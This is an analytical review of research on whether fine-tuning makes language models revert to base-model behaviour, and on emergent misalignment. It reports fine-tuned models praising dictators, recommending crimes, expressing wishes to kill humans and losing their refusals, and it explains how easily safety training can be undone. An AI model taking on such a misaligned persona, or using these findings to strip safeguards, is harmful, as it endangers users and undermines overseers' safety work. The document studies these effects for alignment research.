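Researchers often say a model has "reverted" when fine-tuning removes something it learned in post-training. The word can mean that the model's weights have moved back towards those of the base model, that its output probabilities have, or that a particular old behaviour has reappeared. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

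### Measuring each kind of reversion

For the weights, the question is whether the fine-tuning update points from the assistant towards the base model:

c = cos(θ_tuned − θ_assistant, θ_base − θ_assistant)

A positive cosine means that the update points partly back, but it doesn't guarantee that the model ends up closer to the base model, because the sideways part of the step adds distance. If R is the distance from the assistant to the base model and u is the norm of the update, the new squared distance to the base model is

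R² + u² − 2Ruc

This is smaller than R² only if the cosine c is greater than u/(2R). If the update is a tenth as long as R, c must be above 0.05 for the update to bring the model any closer.

In a model with seven billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.00001 with any fixed direction. A measured cosine of 0.001 would therefore be far larger than chance would explain, but only a thousandth of the update's length would point back towards the base model.

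Behaviour can revert completely even when this cosine is zero. For example, suppose a model has two weights and refuses whenever w₁ − w₂ is above 0.5. The base model, at (0, 0), does not refuse, but the assistant, at (1, 0), does. Fine-tuning then moves the assistant's weights to (1, 1), where the difference is 0 again, so it stops refusing, as the base model did. The fine-tuning update was (0, 1), while the displacement from the assistant back to the base model is (−1, 0), so c is 0. The distance from the base model has also grown from 1 to 1.41.

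For outputs, one can measure the assistant's KL divergence from the base model on a fixed set of prompts, before and after fine-tuning. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a quarter of the gap has closed. A useful control would be to add random noise to the assistant's weights, with the same norm as the fine-tuning change, since damaging the assistant might bring its outputs closer to those of many models.

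The best evidence that a model has returned to a particular pre-training behaviour is that the base model does it and the fine-tuning data do not teach it. An example is continuing a request with more questions instead of answering it. Compliance with harmful requests is a weak sign. For instance, the orderly answer about robbing a bank from Cao and colleagues' Llama looked at least as much like Alpaca as like a base model.

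### The elasticity account

The best-known argument that further training returns a model to its pre-training behaviour is in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper calls this effect elasticity.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 12.5% takes three. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the training text, so the text can be stored in fewer bits.

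Models see far more data before post-training than during it. One recent set of models learned from 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in its first stage. Lengthening the encoding of the larger dataset by 0.01 bits per token would add 5.5 billion bits, as much as adding about 1.4 bits per token to the smaller one. A model that has to keep the combined length short therefore does best to compress the smaller dataset less well.

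Ji and colleagues conclude that when further training disturbs a model, the change in compression on each dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. They compare the datasets to springs connected in series. The same force acts on every spring, and the stiffest, which represents the pre-training data, stretches least.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* derives two predictions from this, called resistance and rebound. Resistance means a pre-trained model tends to keep its original output distribution. Rebound means the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to that distribution when someone reverses the training. The paper reports both effects in several language models. In one test, a model continues the first few words of a film review, and its score is how often the continuation is positive. Researchers can train the model on positive reviews, then switch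 to negative ones and see how quickly the score falls.

Two problems keep this from proving a pull towards pre-training. First, the theory treats the model as still having to compress all the data it has ever seen, but ordinary fine-tuning computes gradients from the new data alone, so the volume of pre-training data can matter only through its effect on the weights. Second, reversed training itself changes the behaviour, since a model trained on negative reviews will learn to write them whether or not anything pulls it back. A cleaner test of rebound would use data unrelated to the behaviour.

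### When pre-training teaches good behaviour

If models keep what they learned in pre-training, good behaviour learned there should last too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

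Before post-training, a model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI and 51% for one whose data included text about badly behaved AI. All the models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The effect of pre-training thus lasted through post-training, as resistance predicts.

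The model trained on the bad examples is harder to explain by a simple pull towards pre-training, which would have kept it the most misaligned. It was the most misaligned before post-training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

They also found that adding the documents only during the last 10% of base-model training captured most of the benefit. A small amount of text late in pre-training can evidently have a lasting effect, so the volume of earlier text does not alone determine how the model will behave.

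These comparisons concern resistance. Rebound is a claim about what happens when training continues after post-training, and there the weights can be checked directly.

### Do the weights move back?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B chat model on between 10 and 500 harmful examples from four datasets. They measured the cosine between each update and the alignment direction, which runs from the base model's weights to the chat model's. The average cosine was 0.00063.

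The alignment direction points away from the base model, so reversing it to point back changes the sign of the cosine, giving −0.00063. At face value, this means harmful training moved the weights very slightly away from the base model, at an angle of 90.04 degrees to the direction back.

The figure for random directions suggests that even this sign is unreliable. A random direction is as likely to have a negative cosine as a positive one, so the average should be near zero. Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.0085, with almost no variation. That is about 700 times the typical size of a random cosine for seven billion weights. They probably averaged absolute values over much shorter vectors, since vectors of about ten thousand entries, roughly one row of a weight matrix, would give such a figure.

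If they treated the harmful updates in the same way, the sign of that cosine is lost too. The harmful cosines are also 13 times smaller than the random ones, which is strange. Yang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the alignment direction encodes safety, but real updates have no obvious reason to be closer to perpendicular than random ones, so the two figures may not be comparable. The harmful updates were still almost perpendicular to the line between the two models, which is evidence against a large return along this line but not against a small one. The signed cosine of a harmless fine-tune, computed over all the weights at once, would be a better baseline than random noise.

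Yang and colleagues also measured how far they could move the assistant in each direction before it became unsafe. Llama-2 stayed safe over a step 13 times longer along the alignment direction than along a harmful direction, and for Gemma-2-9B the ratio was 67. Safety is evidently much more sensitive to some sideways movements than to movement along the alignment direction. But the measure uses the longest safe step on either side, so the large ratios could come from steps away from the base model.

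Their training method provides a more direct test. It penalises the part of an update outside the alignment direction. They trained Llama-2 to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The penalty cut harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%. When they instead penalised movement along the alignment direction, harmful answers remained common. If the damage had come from the model moving back along that direction, this second penalty should have helped.

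The first penalty's success is harder to interpret. Nearly all of an update lies outside any one direction, so the penalty may work mainly by keeping the update small. Comparing updates of equal norm would test this.

The overall cosine could hide a few important weights moving back toward the base model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They compared the gradients of individual training examples with the direction back to the base model, using only the 1,000 weights that post-training had changed most in each part of the network they studied. In one part of the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was 0.28 for examples with large gradients and 0.24 for examples with medium-sized gradients. In the middle layers, it was close to zero.

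Bach and colleagues treat this as preliminary support for reversion, but that interpretation depends on the sign of the gradient they used. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that increases the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If they used that gradient unchanged, a positive cosine means that these examples push the weights away from the base model. The difference between the two groups is also small. In Llama's last feed-forward layer, the values were 0.104 and 0.102.

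### Do the outputs move back?

The evidence that a model's outputs return to their pre-training behaviour is better. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They chose the examples in three ways: by largest gradient, at random, and by closeness to the median gradient. They then measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model and from the original assistant.

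| Model and training examples | KL to base model | KL to assistant | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

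In both models, the fine-tunes that moved further from the assistant also ended up closer to the base model and complied with more harmful requests. This pattern is consistent with outputs reverting to pre-training behaviour. Without the untuned assistant's distance from the base model, one can rank the fine-tunes but not calculate how much of the gap each one closed.

After training on the largest gradients, Qwen was closer to its base model than to its assistant, while Llama was still much closer to its assistant. Yet attacks succeeded about equally often, at 18.4% for Qwen and 15.1% for Llama. This weakens the link between returning to base-model behaviour and losing safety, since a model can evidently lose much of its safety while most of its outputs still resemble the assistant's.

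Answer length may explain part of the shift. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, which the assistant would normally answer at length. Learning to answer briefly moves a model away from its assistant behaviour and may bring it closer to the base model without restoring anything the base model did. Measuring the divergence separately on harmful requests and ordinary questions would help distinguish a change of style from a loss of safety.

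### Rebound without a pull towards pre-training

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains rebound by splitting the change in safety caused by supervised fine-tuning into a "driving force", which depends on the training data, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current answers. Fine-tuning makes answers more likely if they are more common in the data than in the model's own output, and less likely if they are less common. This explanation does not refer to the volume of pre-training data.

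In the simplest case, where learning one answer does not affect any other, the rebound force is

−s · C_safe + (1 − s) · C_unsafe

Here, s is the probability of a safe answer. C_safe is the sum of the squared probabilities of the safe answers, which measures how concentrated they are. C_unsafe is the same for unsafe answers. A negative total pushes the model towards unsafe answers.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and spreads its unsafe answers evenly over ten possibilities, so C_unsafe is 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, C_safe is 1 and the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings, C_safe is 0.1 and the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. Refusals that always use the same words should therefore be much easier to undo than refusals with varied wording.

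The name "rebound force" can mislead, because the force cannot move a model by itself. If the training data match the model's own outputs exactly, the driving force cancels the rebound force and the model does not change. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on answers close to a model's own causes little forgetting. The rebound force also does not depend on what the base model did. It works against whichever kind of answer is common and concentrated now, so it can improve a misaligned model or worsen an aligned one.

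To test the theory, Huang and colleagues briefly trained base models on Alpaca to follow instructions. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 8,192 safe answers to harmful prompts, followed by unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Similarly, models trained first on harmful advice lost most of their misalignment after a few steps on good advice.

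Ji and colleagues predicted that more deeply aligned models would return faster, whereas Huang and colleagues emphasise that the return was rapid at every depth of alignment. These claims are compatible because a safer model has more safety to lose, so if it returns to the pre-alignment level at about the same time as the others, it has lost safety faster.

Training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards harm directly, so Huang and colleagues also used Alpaca as the second stage. Safety declined again, and faster in models that had learned a narrow set of refusals, as their theory predicts. But these models had already trained on Alpaca at the start, so some of the decline could come from relearning its style of always answering. A dataset the models had never seen would have been a better choice.

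### Traces of earlier fine-tuning

A model's safety score can return to its old level without the model returning to its old state. For each reversed model, Huang and colleagues picked the moment when the safety score was within half a percentage point of its starting level. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the safe answers from the first stage.

In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the starting model, −1.152 for a model that had received 128 steps of safety training before the reversal, and −1.041 for one that had received 1,024. These values correspond to probabilities of 25%, 32% and 35% for a typical token. The same order appeared in all three runs, and in similar experiments with positive and negative film reviews. For misaligned advice, the values also stayed above the starting level but did not rise steadily with the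 amount of training.

The models also relearned the first stage faster when they had trained on it for longer, even though their scores had returned to the starting level. The same was true of misalignment, so a model that seems aligned after training on good advice may need only a few steps of training on bad advice to become misaligned again.

These traces are consistent with elasticity, which describes a tendency and does not require a complete return. But they show that a pull towards pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, because two models with the same base and the same current score can differ depending on their training history.

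The log-probabilities alone are not conclusive. Both stages used answers to harmful prompts, so training on unsafe answers could also make the words used in safe answers more probable. Testing a model trained only on the second stage would show how large this effect is. The faster relearning is stronger evidence because it shows that the difference affects later training.

### Why suppressed behaviour stays recoverable

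Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that this kind of residue remains because fine-tuning changes a model's outputs much sooner than it changes the internal features behind them.

The researchers used an artificial language so that they would know every rule. In their main experiment, each symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of smaller symbols, and the process repeated over four levels. After pre-training a small model on the full language, they fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The deleted pairs' share of the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero.

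Luo and colleagues tested whether the model still recognised the deleted pairs by swapping a permitted pair in the input for a deleted one with the same meaning and comparing the model's internal activity. For a long time the two inputs produced almost the same activity, and the model could still use deleted pairs in its input to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

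The proposed reason is that two kinds of movement change the weights at different speeds. Since Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate η, a weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps if the gradient keeps pushing the same way. If the pushes vary at random, they mostly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

- D/η for a steady push
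- (D/η)² for random noise

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a distance of 0.01, that is 100 steps against 10,000.

Tripling the learning rate should then make the outputs change three times as fast and the features decay nine times as fast. Results at three learning rates matched both predictions. Luo and colleagues also changed the training objective so that it ignored tokens the model had already suppressed. The suppression levelled off, but the features decayed at the same rate as before, so the decay comes from noise in the updates rather than from further suppression.

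A similar pattern appeared in natural language. A small model pre-trained on English and French stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only fine-tuning, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. When French was reintroduced before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but afterwards it relearned French much less easily. In two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder trained to use particular formatting conventions, this separation between behaviour and representation appeared only in some cases, so it's unclear how widely the result applies to large models.

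If safety training works in the same way, it stops a base model from giving harmful answers but leaves the features that produce them mostly intact. A later fine-tune then only has to change the outputs, which is quick. A model can also lose refusal in this way, as Cao and colleagues' models seem to have done. Neither change requires the weights to move back towards those of the base model. The same mechanism may help to explain why models can recall memorised text that earlier training had suppressed.

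The accounts differ on the effect of very long safety training. On the elasticity account, deeper alignment makes the return faster, whereas Luo and colleagues expect enough further training to eventually destroy the old features and make the return slower. Huang and colleagues' experiments could not show this, because their safety training lasted at most 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005. That is 200 times lower than the rate in Luo and colleagues' main experiments, so if the same scaling holds, the features would take 40,000 times as many steps to decay.

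The decay also depends on how freely the weights can change. When Luo and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, the model still stopped producing the deleted pairs but could keep its representation of them throughout fine-tuning. Developers use similar penalties to protect useful skills, which may also preserve unwanted behaviour in a form that later training can recover.

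## Is emergent misalignment a return to the base model or something newly learned?

If post-training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it, even a narrow fine-tune might bring it back. Some researchers explain emergent misalignment this way. Others argue that the narrow examples teach the model to be bad in general.

### The original experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. In one example, reprinted in Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a user asks for a program that copies a file under a new name, and the program in the answer also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After this training, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

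Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate, because the researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

Betley and colleagues also ran two control fine-tunes. One used secure code, and the other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to want flawed code, such as testing a security scanner. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The second control shows that flawed code alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment, and that the effect depended on whether the request made the same answer deceptive or helpful.

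The contrast is less reliable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. With both seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code. When Nadaf repeated the educational comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

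Much of the later research therefore uses bad advice instead of code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Between 18% and 39% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and fewer than 1% were incoherent. Qwen's Coder model, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not.

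### The case for reversion

Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment that post-training added. On this account, post-training builds a shared safeguard against insecure code and toxic answers. Training the model to write insecure code weakens the whole safeguard, so the model returns to how it behaved before post-training.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model gave similar probabilities to one harmful answer, in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the assistant gave it a much lower probability. The models' predictions for the word after "I wish I could" showed the same pattern. The assistant concentrated its probability on words like "help", while the other two spread theirs over more options, including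 "control" and "erase".

Those illustrations come from a single question. The systematic evidence covers nine datasets, with 400 examples from each. The table gives the average log-probability of the answers in four of these datasets. Values closer to zero mean the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Text | Assistant | Base model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
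| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |

The pattern that looks like reversion in the first row also appears in the last two rows, where the text is true or harmless. Giordani acknowledges that aligned and misaligned datasets do not differ here. The likely reason is that the assistant concentrates its probability on its own phrasing, so it assigns low probability to text written by anyone else. Fine-tuning on insecure code weakened this tendency. The model did lose something that post-training added, but the loss has no particular connection with harm.

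On eight of the nine datasets, the insecure-code model went past the base model's values, assigning the text a higher probability than the base model did. Giordani also measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On all nine datasets, the insecure-code model's entropy was closer to the assistant's than to the base model's.

A better test would compare the probabilities each model assigns to a toxic answer and a refusal to the same harmful question. A general change of style would then largely cancel out. Giordani used such pairs in a different analysis but did not report these probabilities.

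### Do similar probabilities show a common cause?

Even if the two models were similar only on harmful text, they might produce it for different reasons. A base model may give a murderous wish some probability because its varied training text includes stories about murderous robots. A fine-tuned model may give the wish the same probability because it now answers as that kind of character. A single probability cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing the models on many questions can, because a model that had fully reverted should misbehave on the same questions as its base model and to the same degree.

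Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made this comparison with Qwen models fine-tuned on narrow datasets. On 320 questions about harm, all seven misaligned models scored significantly differently from their base models. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so the base model's scores account for about 9% of the variation between questions. On 1,414 everyday questions, the average correlation was again 0.30, and three of five models differed significantly from their base model.

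A correlation of 0.30 is weak support for reversion, and part of it may arise only because some questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking against a base model from another family to see how much of the correlation is specific to the model's own base. They also had to ask the base models the questions in a different format, which may have lowered the correlation.

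Giordani's third kind of evidence is the models' internal activity. Giordani defines an "alignment direction" as the average difference between the assistant's and the base model's activity on insecure code. Along this direction, the insecure-code model stays close to the assistant in the early layers but moves towards the base model from about layer 30. The shift was again similar on harmless text, and the measure misses any movement at right angles to this direction.

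### What the gradients show

Giordani also compared the gradients of the educational dataset with those of the original. The answers are identical, so only the wording of the requests can make the gradients differ. For 400 examples from each dataset, Giordani computed the gradient for one set of weights in the assistant's last attention layer and subtracted the average. Gradients from the same dataset then tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani concludes that the two framings would push the model in different and possibly opposing directions.

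However, subtracting the average can create this opposition. Suppose every insecure example has the gradient (10, 1) and every educational example has (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, so they change the model in almost the same way. Subtracting the average gradient, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The experiment shows that the model responds to the framing, but not that the two kinds of training change it in opposite directions.

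Nadaf's measurements suggest that the two framings affect the model in mostly the same way. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions. Both framings increased it, and their effects had a correlation of 0.99 across 75 groups of prompts. The insecure framing's effect was about 7% stronger. Ordinary chat data also pushed the model towards misaligned answers, and slightly more directly than insecure code did (a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019).

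This partly supports both explanations. Almost any training text seems to push the model slightly towards misaligned answers, which looks like erosion, although Nadaf has not established where this common push comes from. The framing adds to that push, and erosion alone does not explain why a deceptive answer should wear away more alignment than the same answer given honestly.

### Why training finds the general solution

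The rival account begins with Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who found it surprisingly hard to train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. They tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With less than that, it learned neither behaviour well.

What worked was the penalty on changing answers outside medicine. They minimised

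loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL on other subjects

where the KL compares the fine-tuned model with the original assistant. The other subjects included finance, with good and bad answers in both the form and the style of the medical ones. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general questions. The penalty has to apply outside the field of training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the harmful training examples themselves, which prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

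Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal activity, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24 of 48. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution's lowest loss was below the narrow solution's, and it reached that loss with a smaller norm.

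To test stability, they replaced a solution x with

√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the length stays the same. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. At every noise level the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's.

The lower loss is somewhat expected, because the narrow model was also trained to meet a second objective, and adding an objective usually makes a model do worse on the first. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. With both the steering vector and the adapters, the model became broadly misaligned, even though it could have got better at giving bad medical advice while still behaving well elsewhere.

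One possible reason it is easier for a model to give bad advice on everything than only on medicine is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and a rare confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A narrow model gives the bad answer 90% on nineteen questions out of twenty, but it misclassifies the twentieth, about jaw pain, as dental and gives the bad answer 0.1%. Its average loss is 0.45, twice as high, although it did better on nineteen questions. This explanation is untested, and it is hard to reconcile with the mixing experiment, where good advice on other subjects should have raised the loss of a generally bad model too.

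Schreiber and Goldstein saw a similar drift without any penalty. In the runs where insecure code produced extra misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. With training on bad medical advice, broad misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through, perhaps because that advice is closer to the general questions in the test.

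All three of Soligo and colleagues' comparisons restricted the update to one layer, so broad misalignment could be a side effect of LoRA. With few directions available, a model might be unable to learn a narrow rule. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, full fine-tuning also made up to 36% of Qwen-14B's answers misaligned after one pass through the data. Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10%. LoRA is therefore not the sole cause, though nobody has shown that the general solution also has a smaller norm than the narrow one under full fine-tuning.

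### Where does the general solution come from?

Finding that a solution is easy to learn does not explain why. One possible reason is that the model already contains most of it.

The evidence for this is good. The misalignment directions that carry over between fine-tunes also cause misalignment in the original assistant. When Soligo and colleagues added one from a medical fine-tune, the assistant gave misaligned answers up to half the time. Removing such a direction from a sports fine-tune cut its misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in three separate fine-tunes of a small Qwen model. But fine-tunes don't always converge on the same direction. A rank-1 adapter that also caused broad misalignment learned a direction with a cosine of only 0.04 to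 the first one, although their effects were more similar in later layers (0.42).

Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Because the answer's wording is identical, the difference in internal activity reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf found that these differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated fields.

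Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless direction to the original assistant made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So a model can become broadly misaligned without learning any new kind of harm, by making more use of a character it can already represent. Wang and colleagues saw hints of this in models rewarded for bad answers, whose written reasoning sometimes described taking on a "bad boy" persona.

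This evidence has two weaknesses. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the field it was trained on, so it may have prevented the model from learning to play any bad character at all. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either the finished model has other ways of producing it or the later removal was less effective.

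The reckless character could well come from pre-training, since a base model has to imitate all sorts of authors. Both accounts would then involve the base model, but they imply different behaviour. A model that reverts should recover the base model's whole range of voices and its habit of continuing a question instead of answering it, whereas a model that has adopted one character should answer clearly and be consistently bad. The models fine-tuned on bad advice answered coherently more than 99% of the time, which better fits a model that has adopted one character.

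### Models with no safety training to lose

The accounts differ most clearly about models that never had safety training. If misalignment is the loss of that training, fine-tuning should make these models little worse. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained never to refuse a request. Its misalignment score started at 7%, with the misalignment confined to a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did.

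This rules out the loss of refusal training as a necessary cause, but the model could still have reverted by losing its post-training as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning a base model is a stricter test, because a base model has no post-training to lose.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested both base models and assistants by giving them unfinished sentences, which either kind of model can complete, and scoring the completions on a ten-point alignment scale. DeepSeek-V3.1's base model scored on average 1.82 points worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. For the assistant made from it, the gap was 3.74 points. Qwen3-30B's base model also showed a gap, while its instruction-tuned version did not. For each base model, the gap was statistically significant with only one of two seeds, and it may have arisen because secure code improved the model rather than because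 insecure code made it worse. Either way, the content of the code changed the behaviour of models that had no post-training to undo.

Erosion may also contribute to the effect in DeepSeek's assistant, where the gap is larger. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60 between starting alignment and the change). They consider this consistent with erosion, but caution that it may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general. As with rebound, a model that starts with better alignment also has more of it to lose.

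Harmless data provide better evidence that erosion contributes. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular answers caused more. Good chemistry answers teach nothing about harm. Wang and colleagues' good advice did not have this effect, possibly because an AI model wrote it, whereas people wrote the chemistry answers. Training on text unlike a model's own output changes the model more, as Shenfeld and colleagues found when studying forgetting.

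### How easily good data undo it

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This quick recovery does not favour either account, because it could mean that the safeguard was only weakened or that the model switched back to its usual character. The recovery may also be partly an artefact.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as expected. Misalignment fell sharply after forty safe examples, and the model seemed to have become immune, because it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

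The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent immunity disappeared and risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that length largely explains the rapid realignment too. The paper's title overstates this finding, since the initial misalignment was real and they reproduced it. Still, inferring how deep misalignment goes from how fast it disappears requires matching the length of the answers first.

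Recovery can also be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but misaligned answers still appeared, though rarely, when a prompt resembled the original coding data. The model can only have learned to link bad behaviour with that format from the original coding data. Perhaps the later training did not repair the safeguard on coding prompts, but erosion alone would not explain why the damage depends on format.

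Researchers could test the accounts directly by extending Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They would score answers to the same questions from the misaligned model, its base model, and the original assistant instructed to act as a reckless adviser. If the misaligned model's pattern of harmful answers was closer to the base model's, the reversion account would become more plausible again. If it was closer to the role-playing assistant's, the fine-tuning would have taught the model which character to be.

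## How does a control fine-tune show whether the training data caused an effect?

Betley and colleagues could attribute GPT-4o's misalignment to insecure code because they had also trained another copy of the model on secure code, and that copy did not become broadly misaligned. A control fine-tune like this starts from the same model and follows the same procedure, but uses different data. Side effects that do not depend on the data should appear in both models, so a difference between them should come from the data.

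### The estimate

Let S be a score, such as the percentage of harmful answers. The estimated effect of the target data is the change after training on them minus the change after training on the control data:

effect = (S_target − S_start) − (S_control − S_start)

When both runs begin from the same model, S_start cancels and leaves S_target − S_control, so an error in measuring the starting model cannot distort the estimate. The starting score is still needed to interpret the estimate. An 18-point gap could mean that the target data raised harmful answers from 2% to 20% while the control data changed nothing, or that the control data lowered them from 20% to 2% while the target data changed nothing.

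If the two runs begin from different models, there are two starting scores and neither cancels. Some cancellation is also lost when the score is a share of the possible change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, divide each change by the room the starting model had to get worse. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour, their shift is

(r_tuned − r_start) / (1 − r_start)

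Subtracting the control's shift from the target's gives (r_target − r_control) / (1 − r_start). The starting rate cancels in the numerator but remains in the denominator, so a difference of 10 percentage points between the target and the control counts as 0.10 for a behaviour that starts at 0% and as 0.33 for one that starts at 70%.

### What each kind of control tests

Controls differ in how much they share with the target data, and so in what a difference between the two models can show.

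| Control data | Shared with the target data | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Training procedure | Something about the target data matters: content, style or format |
| Unrelated instruction data | Procedure and chat format | The subject or style of the examples matters |
| Same prompts, different completions | Procedure, format and prompts | The answers matter |
| Same completions, different prompts | Procedure, format and answers | The context of the answers matters |
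| Same prompts and answers, shuffled | Procedure, format and wording | The link between prompt and answer matters |
| Synthetic text | Procedure and whatever the designer copies | A property the designer left out matters |

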